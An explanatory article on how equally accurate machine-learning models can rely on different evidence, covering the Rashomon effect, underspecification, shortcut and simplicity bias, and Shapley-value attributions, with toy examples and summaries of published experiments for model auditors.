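# Equal accuracy from different evidence, and what auditors should infer from it

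## What does it mean for two models to be equally accurate on different evidence?

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a category or a decision. A training process adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples with known correct answers, called labels. Developers keep other examples from the same source out of training and test the trained model on them. The model's held-out accuracy is the share of these examples that it gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that people use to score and compare many models.

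Accuracy measures how often a model is right, but not which parts of the input it used. A model that identifies ducks in photographs might rely on the outline of the bird or on the water behind it. Either is enough if the ducks in the photographs are on water and the other animals are not. A model's evidence is the parts or properties of an input that its output depends on. A cue is a single property that predicts the label, such as shape, colour or background.

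This question matters in practice to auditors, by which we mean anyone who must judge a model from a limited number of tests. An auditor could be a regulator, an outside evaluator, a developer deciding on a release, or a user choosing a product. The auditor typically has one model and its score, and wants to know how the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried.

The developer could easily have ended up with a different model. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, list model family and seed among the many decisions that developers make before training starts. A model family is a group of models that share an architecture or function class, such as convolutional networks, transformers, decision trees or linear models. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the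 model's internal numbers, so two runs within one family can differ if their seeds do. Different decisions yield distinct models that may perform about equally well, and they call it "arbitrary" to pick one of these models on its score alone.

### A toy case

Suppose half the images in a collection are red circles and the other half are blue squares. The label is "yes" for 90% of the circles and "no" for 90% of the squares, and neither shape nor colour predicts the exceptions. Rule A answers "yes" to circles and "no" to squares. Rule B answers "yes" to red and "no" to blue.

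Since every circle in this source is red, rules A and B return the same answer on every image. On 1,000 held-out images, both get the same 900 right and fail on the same 100 exceptions. A larger test set from the same source would estimate their 90% accuracy more precisely, but it could not distinguish the rules.

Now someone uses both rules in a place where colour matches shape only half the time, so that half the circles are blue and half the squares are red. The label still follows shape in 90% of cases, whatever the colour. Rule A keeps its 90%. For rule B, split 1,000 new images into two halves:

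- In the 500 images with the old pairing of shape and colour, B gives the same answers as A and gets 450 right.
- In the 500 images with the new pairing, B gives the opposite answer to A, so it is right only where A is wrong, which is 50 times.

That makes 500 out of 1,000, so Rule B's accuracy has fallen to 50%, no better than chance, and the two rules disagree on half the cases. If colour matches shape in a share *m* of cases, B's accuracy is 0.9*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*), which falls from 90% when the cues always match to 10% when they never do.

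A difference like this between the cases in training and testing and the cases in use is called a distribution shift. Before the shift, nothing showed that A was the better rule. If the label had followed colour in the new setting, A would have dropped to 50% and B would have stayed at 90%. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Colour is a shortcut here only because people know that the task is about shape, and the data do not contain that knowledge. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a real three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. The network did very well on new images like the old ones, but it classified them by where the object sat in the picture. No network could have inferred from the training images that shape was the intended cue.

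Larger differences than the toy one turn up in measured results. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, made images from four shapes and four textures, with shape as the label. Their matched test preserves the link between shape and texture that held in training, and their conflict test pairs each shape with the texture of another class. They trained the same small convolutional network in two ways. Ordinary training, on images where texture strongly predicted the label, gave 89.4% on the matched test and 5.6% on the conflict test. When training began with random textures, the figures were 87.7% and 81.2%. So the networks differ by less than two points on the test that most people would run, and by more than 75 on the other. The ordinary network was not merely confused by the odd images, either: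 on 87.9% of them it chose the class of the texture, much as rule B would. (The two networks had different training histories, so this is no proof that one and the same training procedure would produce both.)

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, come closer to the toy case. In one of their training sets, several cues, including colour, shape and scale, each predict the label perfectly. They prove that every network that solves the colour task fits this data, as does every network that solves the shape task, and that no network solves both. To tell which cue a network uses, one needs an image whose cues point to different labels, such as a small blue triangle if small objects, blue objects and triangles each belonged to a different class in training. They trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the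 set where the cues agree, and all three favoured colour, so models from different families can still rely on the same evidence.

### How much can two equally accurate models disagree?

Disagreement has exact limits, and they follow from the error rates alone. Take two models tested on the same cases, with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and suppose that only two answers are possible. The models then differ exactly where one is right and the other wrong. Write *b* for the share of cases that both get wrong. One model errs alone on *e*₁ − *b* of the cases and the other errs alone on *e*₂ − *b*, so the rate of disagreement is

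*d* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*.

For given error rates, *d* depends on *b*, the overlap of the errors. The overlap is largest when the worse model also makes every error the better one makes. Then *b* equals the smaller error rate, and *d* is the difference between the two rates. If the models share no errors, *b* is zero and *d* is the sum of the rates. (When the rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable, so the maximum *d* is lower.) With more than two possible answers, models can also be wrong in different ways, which adds to *d*, but *d* still cannot exceed the sum because every disagreement requires at least one error.

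*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves the upper limit geometrically by treating the labels and the two sets of predictions as three points. The distance between the two sets of predictions cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the labels.

If two models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ made their errors independently, both would be right or both wrong in a share *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) of cases. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this chance baseline to compare the errors of networks and people. With two possible answers, the models disagree in exactly the remaining cases.

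| Accuracy of the two models | Least possible disagreement | Disagreement if errors are independent | Most possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0% | 42% | 60% |
| 95% and 95% | 0% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 70% and 95% | 25% | 32% | 35% |

Two equally accurate models can disagree as often as their error rates allow. Marx and colleagues construct 100 data points and four linear classifiers, each wrong on a different block of 25. All four are 75% accurate, the best a linear classifier can do on those points, yet any two of them disagree on 50 points. Real models tend to fall between full agreement and this maximum. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that language models scoring above 60% on the reasoning benchmark MMLU-Pro gave different answers on 16% to 38% of its questions.

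High accuracy leaves little room for disagreement, but an auditor can rely on a ceiling such as 10% only for cases like those in the test. Rules A and B both scored 90% on the test, so they could have disagreed on up to 20% of cases, but they disagreed on none. In use, their accuracies were 90% and 50%, which meant they had to disagree on between 40% and 60% of cases. They disagreed on 50%, the rate that independent errors would give. Their errors went from identical to unrelated although neither rule had changed, so the rate of disagreement depends on the cases as well as the models.

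### Agreement for different reasons

The minimum disagreement between equally accurate models is zero, and the toy case shows that two models can reach it with no evidence in common. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, cite a less artificial example. Two credit-scoring models made the same prediction on every data point, but the explanation for one model's decisions pointed to gender, while the explanation for the other's pointed to income and tax payments. A lender who compared only their outputs could not have told them apart.

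Two procedures can reach the same answers differently without the difference mattering. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which always put a list in the same order but use different steps. Someone who cares only about the output can ignore the difference. Rules A and B, however, give different answers for a blue circle. Black and colleagues point out that, in general, two models that draw the boundary between classes differently must disagree on some possible input, but nobody will observe the disagreement if the available data contain no such input. An auditor who finds perfect agreement can't tell from that alone whether the models would agree on every input, like the sorting procedures, or disagree on inputs missing from the data, like the rules.

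Disagreement also doesn't prove that two models use different evidence. Both might classify every image by shape but set the boundary between circles and ovals in slightly different places, and so disagree about some ovals.

### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians noticed this problem well before current models. Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest illustration is a regression, an equation that predicts a quantity from several variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three possible equations. Two had no variable in common, so a reader would have drawn unrelated conclusions about which variables matter from equations that predicted equally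 well.

Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting values, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, recalls that he recognised this as a small version of his own large study only after he and 39 colleagues had finished it. They had called the problem underspecification, meaning that a training process could return many models that have equal held-out accuracy but behave differently elsewhere.

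Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the observation into a definition. Choose a class of models *F*, a reference model *f*ref that predicts well, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is then

*R*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*ref) + ε },

where *L* is the expected loss, a measure of how far a model's predictions are from the truth. In practice the reference is often the best model available and the loss is the error rate on held-out cases. If the best model scores 90% and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that scores at least 89%.

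In the toy case, rules A and B both belong to the set even at ε = 0. After the shift, B belongs only if ε is at least 40 points. So membership depends on the data source as much as on the models, which is easy to forget when people speak of "the" set of good models for a task.

Fisher and colleagues used the set to find the most and least that a good model can rely on a given variable. They measure reliance by scrambling the variable and dividing the model's loss after scrambling by its loss before. In the toy data, scrambling colour leaves rule A's error at 10%, a ratio of 1, and raises rule B's from 10% to 50%, a ratio of 5. A model with either ratio can achieve the best available accuracy.

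Nobody can list the whole set of good neural networks for a task, so researchers train many networks and keep those that perform well. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, did this for models that predict a car's next action from a description of the traffic scene. They kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best one's performance. All 100 of their tree-based models qualified, but only 32 of their 116 neural networks did. A collection made this way includes only models that one training procedure reached, so it may leave out other good ones.

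### Three things that go by one name

People use "Rashomon effect" and "multiplicity" for at least three situations, and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separate these situations in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* and measure each on the same networks, in groups of 100 that differ only in chosen sources of randomness.

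One claim is that many near-optimal models exist. A large count need not mean much, since a hundred networks with different internal numbers may all carry out the same rule.

Near-optimal models can also give conflicting predictions on individual cases, which Marx and colleagues named predictive multiplicity. Apicella and colleagues measure it by ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least two models in the set disagree. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, their networks averaged about 86% accuracy, with very little spread, and ambiguity reached roughly 50%. Two models at 86% accuracy can disagree on at most 28% of cases, but ambiguity can be higher because it combines the disagreements of every pair in the set, so adding models never lowers it.

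The number of equally accurate models for a task gives an auditor little information about how often those models contradict one another. On tables of numerical data, networks that differed only in their starting values tended to form the smallest Rashomon sets but showed the most ambiguity. Networks that differed only in the order of their training examples usually formed larger sets and agreed more.

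In the remaining situation, as in the toy case, models give the same prediction for different reasons. Black and colleagues call this procedural multiplicity. Apicella and colleagues call it decision-basis multiplicity, and restrict the term to differences in the input features behind an identical prediction. They looked only at pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, and compared their attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. On the numerical tables, networks with different starting values generally shared fewer of their highest-scoring features than networks that differed only in the order of their training examples. This contrast was weaker on images. Spieker and colleagues describe a stricter experiment by Müller and others, who trained networks from different starting values to give exactly the same outputs on a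 dataset and found that their explanations still differed.

A difference in evidence behind identical predictions is the hardest of the three to establish. Anyone with two models and a test set can count conflicting predictions, but a difference in evidence has to be inferred, and attributions are an imperfect way to infer it. Different attribution methods can give different results for the same model on the same input, and Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap is not conclusive evidence that two networks work by different causal mechanisms.

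## Why does training not settle which evidence a model uses?

The shape rule and the colour rule from the toy case fit the labels equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, worked out what this means for models in practical use.

They start from the training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model. It includes the class of models *F*, the training examples, the algorithm that adjusts the model, and a final check on held-out examples. A pipeline looks for a model in *F* with low risk, which is the expected loss on cases from the training source. Write *F*\* for the set of models that the pipeline could return with nearly the lowest risk. The pipeline is underspecified if *F*\* contains many models. (*F*\* can be smaller than the Rashomon set, which also includes good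 models that the pipeline would never produce.)

If held-out accuracy is the only criterion, factors other than the developer's intentions decide which member of *F*\* training produces. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) list the seed, the order of the data and even the hardware among these factors. They describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The choice is arbitrary because nobody made it by considering which evidence the model would use, but the possible outcomes may not be equally likely, and a pipeline may return one kind of model nearly every time.

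The simplest example in the 2020 paper is a standard model of an epidemic, with no neural network. It has two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease, and the average number of days *T* for which that person stays infectious. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*T*, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 1.2 with *T* = 1 and β = 0.3 with *T* = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the early counts equally well. But the share of the population infected at once at the epidemic's peak is about 1.5% with the first pair of values and 30% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of *T* used in the fitting.

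### Structural and underspecified failure

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from the more familiar structural failure, in which the best-scoring model has to use the shortcut. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs would use the ink. That help would be missing in a clinic that runs the model before a doctor has marked the skin.

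In an underspecified failure, a model that uses the right evidence would score as well as any other, but nothing in the pipeline selects it. The toy case of circles and squares is an example, because the shape rule and the colour rule are both 90% accurate. If colour had predicted the label 95% of the time and shape 90%, the failure would have been structural, because a model that ignored colour would have been less accurate.

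Removing a shortcut lowers the benchmark score in a structural failure, but need not in an underspecified one. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records and relied partly on the time of day at which staff ordered tests. A version trained without the time stamps did equally well on held-out patients. So if a developer objects that removing a shortcut would hurt accuracy, an auditor can ask for the score of a model retrained without it.

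D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model with different seeds to test whether a defect comes from a structural conflict or from a pipeline that does not determine the model's behaviour. A structural conflict should give every run the same defect, because the shortcut improves the score in all of them. If the runs score equally on held-out cases but fail to different degrees elsewhere, the pipeline does not determine that behaviour.

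Variation between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but uniform failure across seeds is weak evidence of a structural conflict. Scimeca and colleagues' networks all favoured colour on data where shape predicted the label just as well. A developer who retrained one of them several times might have found that it favoured colour every time and wrongly concluded that the task required colour.

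### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test is an evaluation on inputs designed to reveal which evidence a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds.

A stratified evaluation divides an ordinary test set by some property and compares the model's scores across the groups. One study did this with ten skin-condition models that differed only in the starting values used for fine-tuning, the further training that fits an already trained network to a new task. Accuracy varied more between models on some skin types than on the whole test set. Sampling noise would not easily explain the variation for one skin type (p = 0.03), but it could for another (p = 0.29). The researchers call these results exploratory.

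A shifted evaluation measures average performance on a test set that differs from the training source in a known way, for example because its images are blurred or were taken with a different camera.

A contrastive evaluation compares the model's outputs on matched inputs that differ in one respect. A model that scores sentence similarity, for example, can compare "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and then with "a woman is walking". If the two scores differ, the model associates the profession with a gender. A shifted evaluation can show that a model does badly on new inputs, but a contrastive one shows which change affected the output.

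### The 2020 experiments

In their largest image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. They tested both groups on ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions at the highest intensity, and on ObjectNet, photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

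| Test | ResNet-50, 50 models | BiT, 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A model's accuracy on one type of corruption was hard to predict from its accuracy on ordinary images or on other corruptions. Pairs of these models disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

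Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 models' accuracy by 56 points on average, while the standard deviation between models was 2.4 points. Most of the drop was therefore common to all 50 models, and no choice among these seeds would have avoided it. The experiment shows that ordinary accuracy does not fully determine how a model behaves on corrupted images, but it does not show that underspecification caused most of the failure.

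Their medical example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease detectable in photographs of the retina. Ten models differed only in their starting values for fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, which alone would widen the spread, but a comparison that allowed for sampling error still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models also gave probabilities that matched the actual rate of disease about equally well on each of the four familiar camera types, but differed on the new one.

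For language, they used BERT, a model that developers pretrain on a large body of general text and then fine-tune. They pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times, which gave 100 models. On one task, deciding which of two people a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%.

Each sentence in the stress test mentioned two people, one of them by profession, and its wording was enough to determine the answer. For each profession, the researchers measured how much a model's answer changed with the gender of the pronoun. Across the 100 models, the correlation between these changes and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed altered this behaviour about as much as changing the model type. Accuracy did not reliably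 predict how much a model depended on gender. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, which means that a developer who downloads a pretrained model inherits some of its reliance on such cues.

### What later work confirmed and limited

Models that differ only in their seed also get different scores on ordinary tests, but nearly all of that difference can be noise from a finite test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart on the test set. When he split the test images into two halves, the top quarter of networks on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. A developer who picks the seed with the highest test score therefore gains almost no accuracy on other images.

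This supports D'Amour and colleagues' starting point, because it means runs of a standard pipeline perform almost equally well on data from the training source. Jordan also found that the differences between runs were real when the test data came from a different distribution.

A seed that does well on one stress test may not do well on the next. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines a stricter property, whether small changes to an input provably cannot change the model's answer. On handwritten digits, the seeds that did best on one test set also tended to do best on another, with correlations of at least 0.966. On images of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. Choosing the best of several seeds is therefore reasonable for some tasks but much less reliable for others.

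Variation between seeds also makes it harder to show that one method beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to the usual statistical test in medical imaging, so a claim of superiority needs stronger evidence. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a language model with 35 billion parameters, identical except for the seed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or method that the researchers tried. The same pipeline produced consistent behaviour in other respects, since all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and the average length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

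#### Does large-scale pretraining reduce the problem?

More pretraining data helps only partly. BiT, with its 300 million extra images, was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every corruption in the table, and pairs of BiT models disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images, about half the rate for ResNet-50. But accuracy still varied between seeds, and on altered contrast and ObjectNet it varied more than twice as much as ResNet-50's. All 30 BiT models also started from the same pretrained network, so the comparison leaves out any variation that a different pretraining run would have added.

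The stability of fine-tuning also depends on the pretrained model. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) repeats the fine-tuning of four models on chest X-rays with three new seeds. The score, which ranges from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of at most 0.001 for two models and 0.014 for the least stable.

Pretraining is expensive to repeat, so there is less evidence about the effect of its seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports 45 new pretraining runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Apart from a few outlying runs, training generally followed a very similar course whatever the seed. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters. Substantial variation remained when only the models' starting values changed, although their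 general ability to predict text was relatively stable.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show that pretrained models that look alike can diverge after fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw only code names for the cities, not their coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task about angles, using sets of cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on a mix of the two regions.

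After pretraining, the losses of all 278 models fell within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, the median model got 89% on new questions of the familiar kind, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 that generalised well, so selecting models by that loss didn't help. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models near the borderline.

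The difference traces to the models' internal representations of the cities. Training a poor model to imitate a good one's outputs on ordinary pretraining text made the two agree more often, but the poor model's accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at about 7%. Training two poor models to copy the good one's internal representation raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. A similar transfer worked in language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Two pretrained models can therefore agree on most of their training text and still differ in what they will learn next.

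Results so far suggest that large-scale pretraining makes models perform better under distribution shift and moves some of the arbitrary choice of evidence into pretraining. The repeated pretraining runs described here stop at 1.3 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how much the seed matters in the largest current models.

### Simple cues

Random seeds explain why identical pipelines produce different models, but not why so many models learn the same shortcut. That is partly due to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules.

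*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) makes the idea precise by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using one cue alone. The boundary needs one piece if every positive case lies above zero and every negative case below, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

In one experiment, researchers joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image, so that every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four different convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs between images hardly changed the networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits left them unable to tell the classes apart. One of the networks reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

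The bias can even lower accuracy. In another dataset, a simple cue predicted the label 95% of the time, and several complex cues predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95%. Without the simple cue, networks of the same kind learned the complex cues and scored 100%. Every network failed in the same way although a better-scoring rule existed, so neither a structural conflict nor the choice of random seed explains the failure.

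Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can learn to rely on the simpler of two cues, even when both predict the class perfectly. In their data, a single threshold on the simple cue separates the classes, while the classes alternate across three bands of the other cue. Under their assumptions, a few steps of training give the simple cue a large weight and leave the weights on the other close to their random starting values. The network then has close to zero error using the simple cue alone.

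This is a tendency of standard training, not a limit on what networks can represent. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies a different way of finding networks to the same digits and photographs and obtains ones that do use the photographs.

A simple cue is hard to define in general, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes several competing definitions. Some researchers call a cue simple if it varies slowly across the input, others if a linear classifier can read it from an untrained network, and others if it is a rule with a short description. The paper distinguishes a cue's predictivity, the share of examples in which it matches the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract and use it.

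The second term, availability, comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), which shows that a model can rely on a readily available cue over a more predictive one. Availability and predictivity are not fully independent in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the label. It also finds that the measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another.

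Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine simplicity and predictivity in one quantity. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

*C* + *N* × *x*,

where *C* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and *x* is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. With few examples, the cheap rule wins. Setting the totals for a colour rule and a shape rule equal gives the size of the dataset at which shape takes over:

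*N* = (*C*shape − *C*colour) / (*x*colour − *x*shape).

Suppose the shape rule takes 600 more bits to describe but saves 0.3 bits per example. The switch then comes at 2,000 examples. If the two cues predict the label equally well, as in the toy case, the shape rule saves nothing per example and the switch never comes. This fits a more general result that more data of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity.

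In a test of the theory on coloured images of digits, networks had to tell small numbers from large ones. Across many versions of the data, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Some images carried a complicated watermark that predicted the label better than the digit did, and with enough examples the networks switched from using the digit to using the watermark. A larger training set can therefore lead a network to replace a good rule with a shortcut that was too complex to be worth learning from less data.

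An auditor would find these predictions hard to reproduce, because Marty and colleagues estimated *C* for each cue by training networks on special datasets in which only that cue was informative. The researchers also assume that each rule uses a separate set of cues, but real networks shift gradually and can use several at once.

### Reliable cues

The history of training matters as well as the final dataset. Park and colleagues varied how reliably texture predicted the label early in training, which they call early cue precision. In one experiment, they laid a texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph and set the probability that the texture matched the object's class. They used seven fixed image representations, six of them from pretrained networks, and trained a simple classifier on top of each.

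When texture matched the object's class in 10% of training images, which is chance for ten classes, the classifiers identified the object in 57% of images whose texture indicated another class. That figure fell to 45% when texture matched in 75% of training images, and to 11% when it always matched. In the last case, the classifiers chose the texture's class 86% of the time. Accuracy fell 12 points between the 10% and 75% conditions but 34 points between 75% and 100%, so even a minority of counterexamples considerably reduced the classifiers' reliance on texture.

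Degrading the training images did not stop a classifier from relying on texture when texture still predicted the label. Of two classifiers built on the same vision transformer, one trained on clear images whose texture matched the object half the time, and the other on degraded images whose texture always matched. They scored 89.4% and 89.1%, respectively, on tests that preserved their own training conditions, but 72.5% and 3.7% when texture and object conflicted.

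The benefit of unreliable texture did not last. Park and colleagues also trained two whole networks from scratch, which averaged 30.5% on the conflicting images with the match at 10%. After one pass through new data in which texture was a strong cue, the average fell to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero. An auditor's findings about which evidence a model uses may therefore no longer hold after fine-tuning. However, the textures were artificial, and natural shortcuts might behave differently.

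### Can an auditor predict the cue in advance?

In 2026, researchers tried to predict which of two cues in a text a classifier would use. They took 37 features that a passage can have or lack, such as Spanish, computer code, an emotional tone or lies. They trained classifiers on data in which two features always appeared together, for example to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. They could build 663 pairs of features and ran each pair in both possible combinations, for a total of 1,326 comparisons. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

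The researchers gave each feature one number, its strength, much like a chess player's rating. The difference between two strengths should equal the log odds that the classifier follows the stronger feature over the weaker one, so a difference of 5 corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1. They fitted the strengths with one pair of features left out, then predicted which feature the classifier would follow in that pair. The classifier followed the stronger feature in 92.4% of pairs when they fine-tuned the whole model, and in 96.5% when they trained only a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations as input.

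The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, a spelling that replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest. So if all the lies in a training set also share a tone, a classifier meant to detect lies may well detect the tone instead. A reward model, which learns from human preferences to score another model's outputs, showed the same ranking. In a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, harmfulness became more competitive under fine-tuning, but the other safety features gained less.

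The ranking carried over well to other language models but less well between training methods. The rankings from fine-tuning and from probes had a correlation of only 0.63, so an auditor who knows the model and the data but not the method could wrongly predict which cue the model uses. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely on it more, but barely affected a probe.

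A single number per feature sometimes wasn't enough. When the model was trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones, it followed mood. When the researchers changed the pairs to confident, sad passages and hesitant, happy ones, it followed confidence. The approach was also less reliable when they tied together six features instead of two. The researchers left most of the execution to AI tools and did not review the code in detail. The main author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but puts about 80% probability on the overall story being correct.

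These results let an auditor make a useful guess about which cues a model uses, but only if the auditor knows which cues occurred together in the training data and has cue strengths measured with a similar training method. The guess is then good enough to decide which stress test to run first. It can't account for a cue that nobody thought to list, and natural data usually contain many cues that each predict the label only part of the time.

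Predictions of which feature a model will use are least useful when the two features are about equally strong. For those pairs, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used, so an auditor has to test the finished model. About 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced models that used neither feature and gave the same answer to nearly every passage.

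## How can one find out which evidence a model uses?

Most tests of a trained model involve changing the input or something inside the network and recording the effect on the output. The choice of what to change can reverse the conclusion, as it did in a long debate about whether convolutional networks recognise objects by texture or by shape.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a common attribution score for tables of data, such as loan applications. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates a version of this value, which Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*.

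Let *S* be the set of features whose real values the model receives. It can't run with the others missing, so SHAP fills them in from other rows of data, called the background. The value of the set, *v*(*S*), is the model's average output over these completed inputs. If there are *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

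where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. Each term contains the change in output when *i* joins the set. The weights average this change over all the orders in which the features could join. Two features can join in only two orders, so for shape and colour the formula becomes

φ(colour) = ½ [ *v*(colour) − *v*(neither) ] + ½ [ *v*(both) − *v*(shape) ].

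Shapley values can separate the colour rule from the shape rule in the toy case, which held-out accuracy could not do. Suppose the image is a red circle, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, and the background is the original collection of red circles and blue squares. Under the colour rule, *v*(neither) is 0.5, because half the background is red. Knowing that the image is red raises the value to 1, while knowing only that it is a circle leaves it at 0.5. Colour therefore gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and shape gets ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. Under the shape rule, the scores are reversed.

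They succeed because filling in the missing feature creates blue circles and red squares, which the collection doesn't contain. If one avoids such unnatural images by filling in only values that occur together in the data, a known circle is always red, *v*(shape) and *v*(colour) are both 1, and each cue gets 0.25 under either rule. In general, if the completed inputs all occur in the data, two models that agree on the data must get the same scores. Hwang and colleagues call the treatment of absent features a modelling decision, and an auditor needs to know which treatment the software uses.

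Even with the unnatural images, rules that use different evidence can still get the same scores. The table adds two rules that also match the others on every image in the collection.

| Rule for answering "yes" | *v*(neither) | *v*(colour) | *v*(shape) | *v*(both) | φ(colour) | φ(shape) | Answer for a blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Red | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
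| Red and circle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| Red or circle | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

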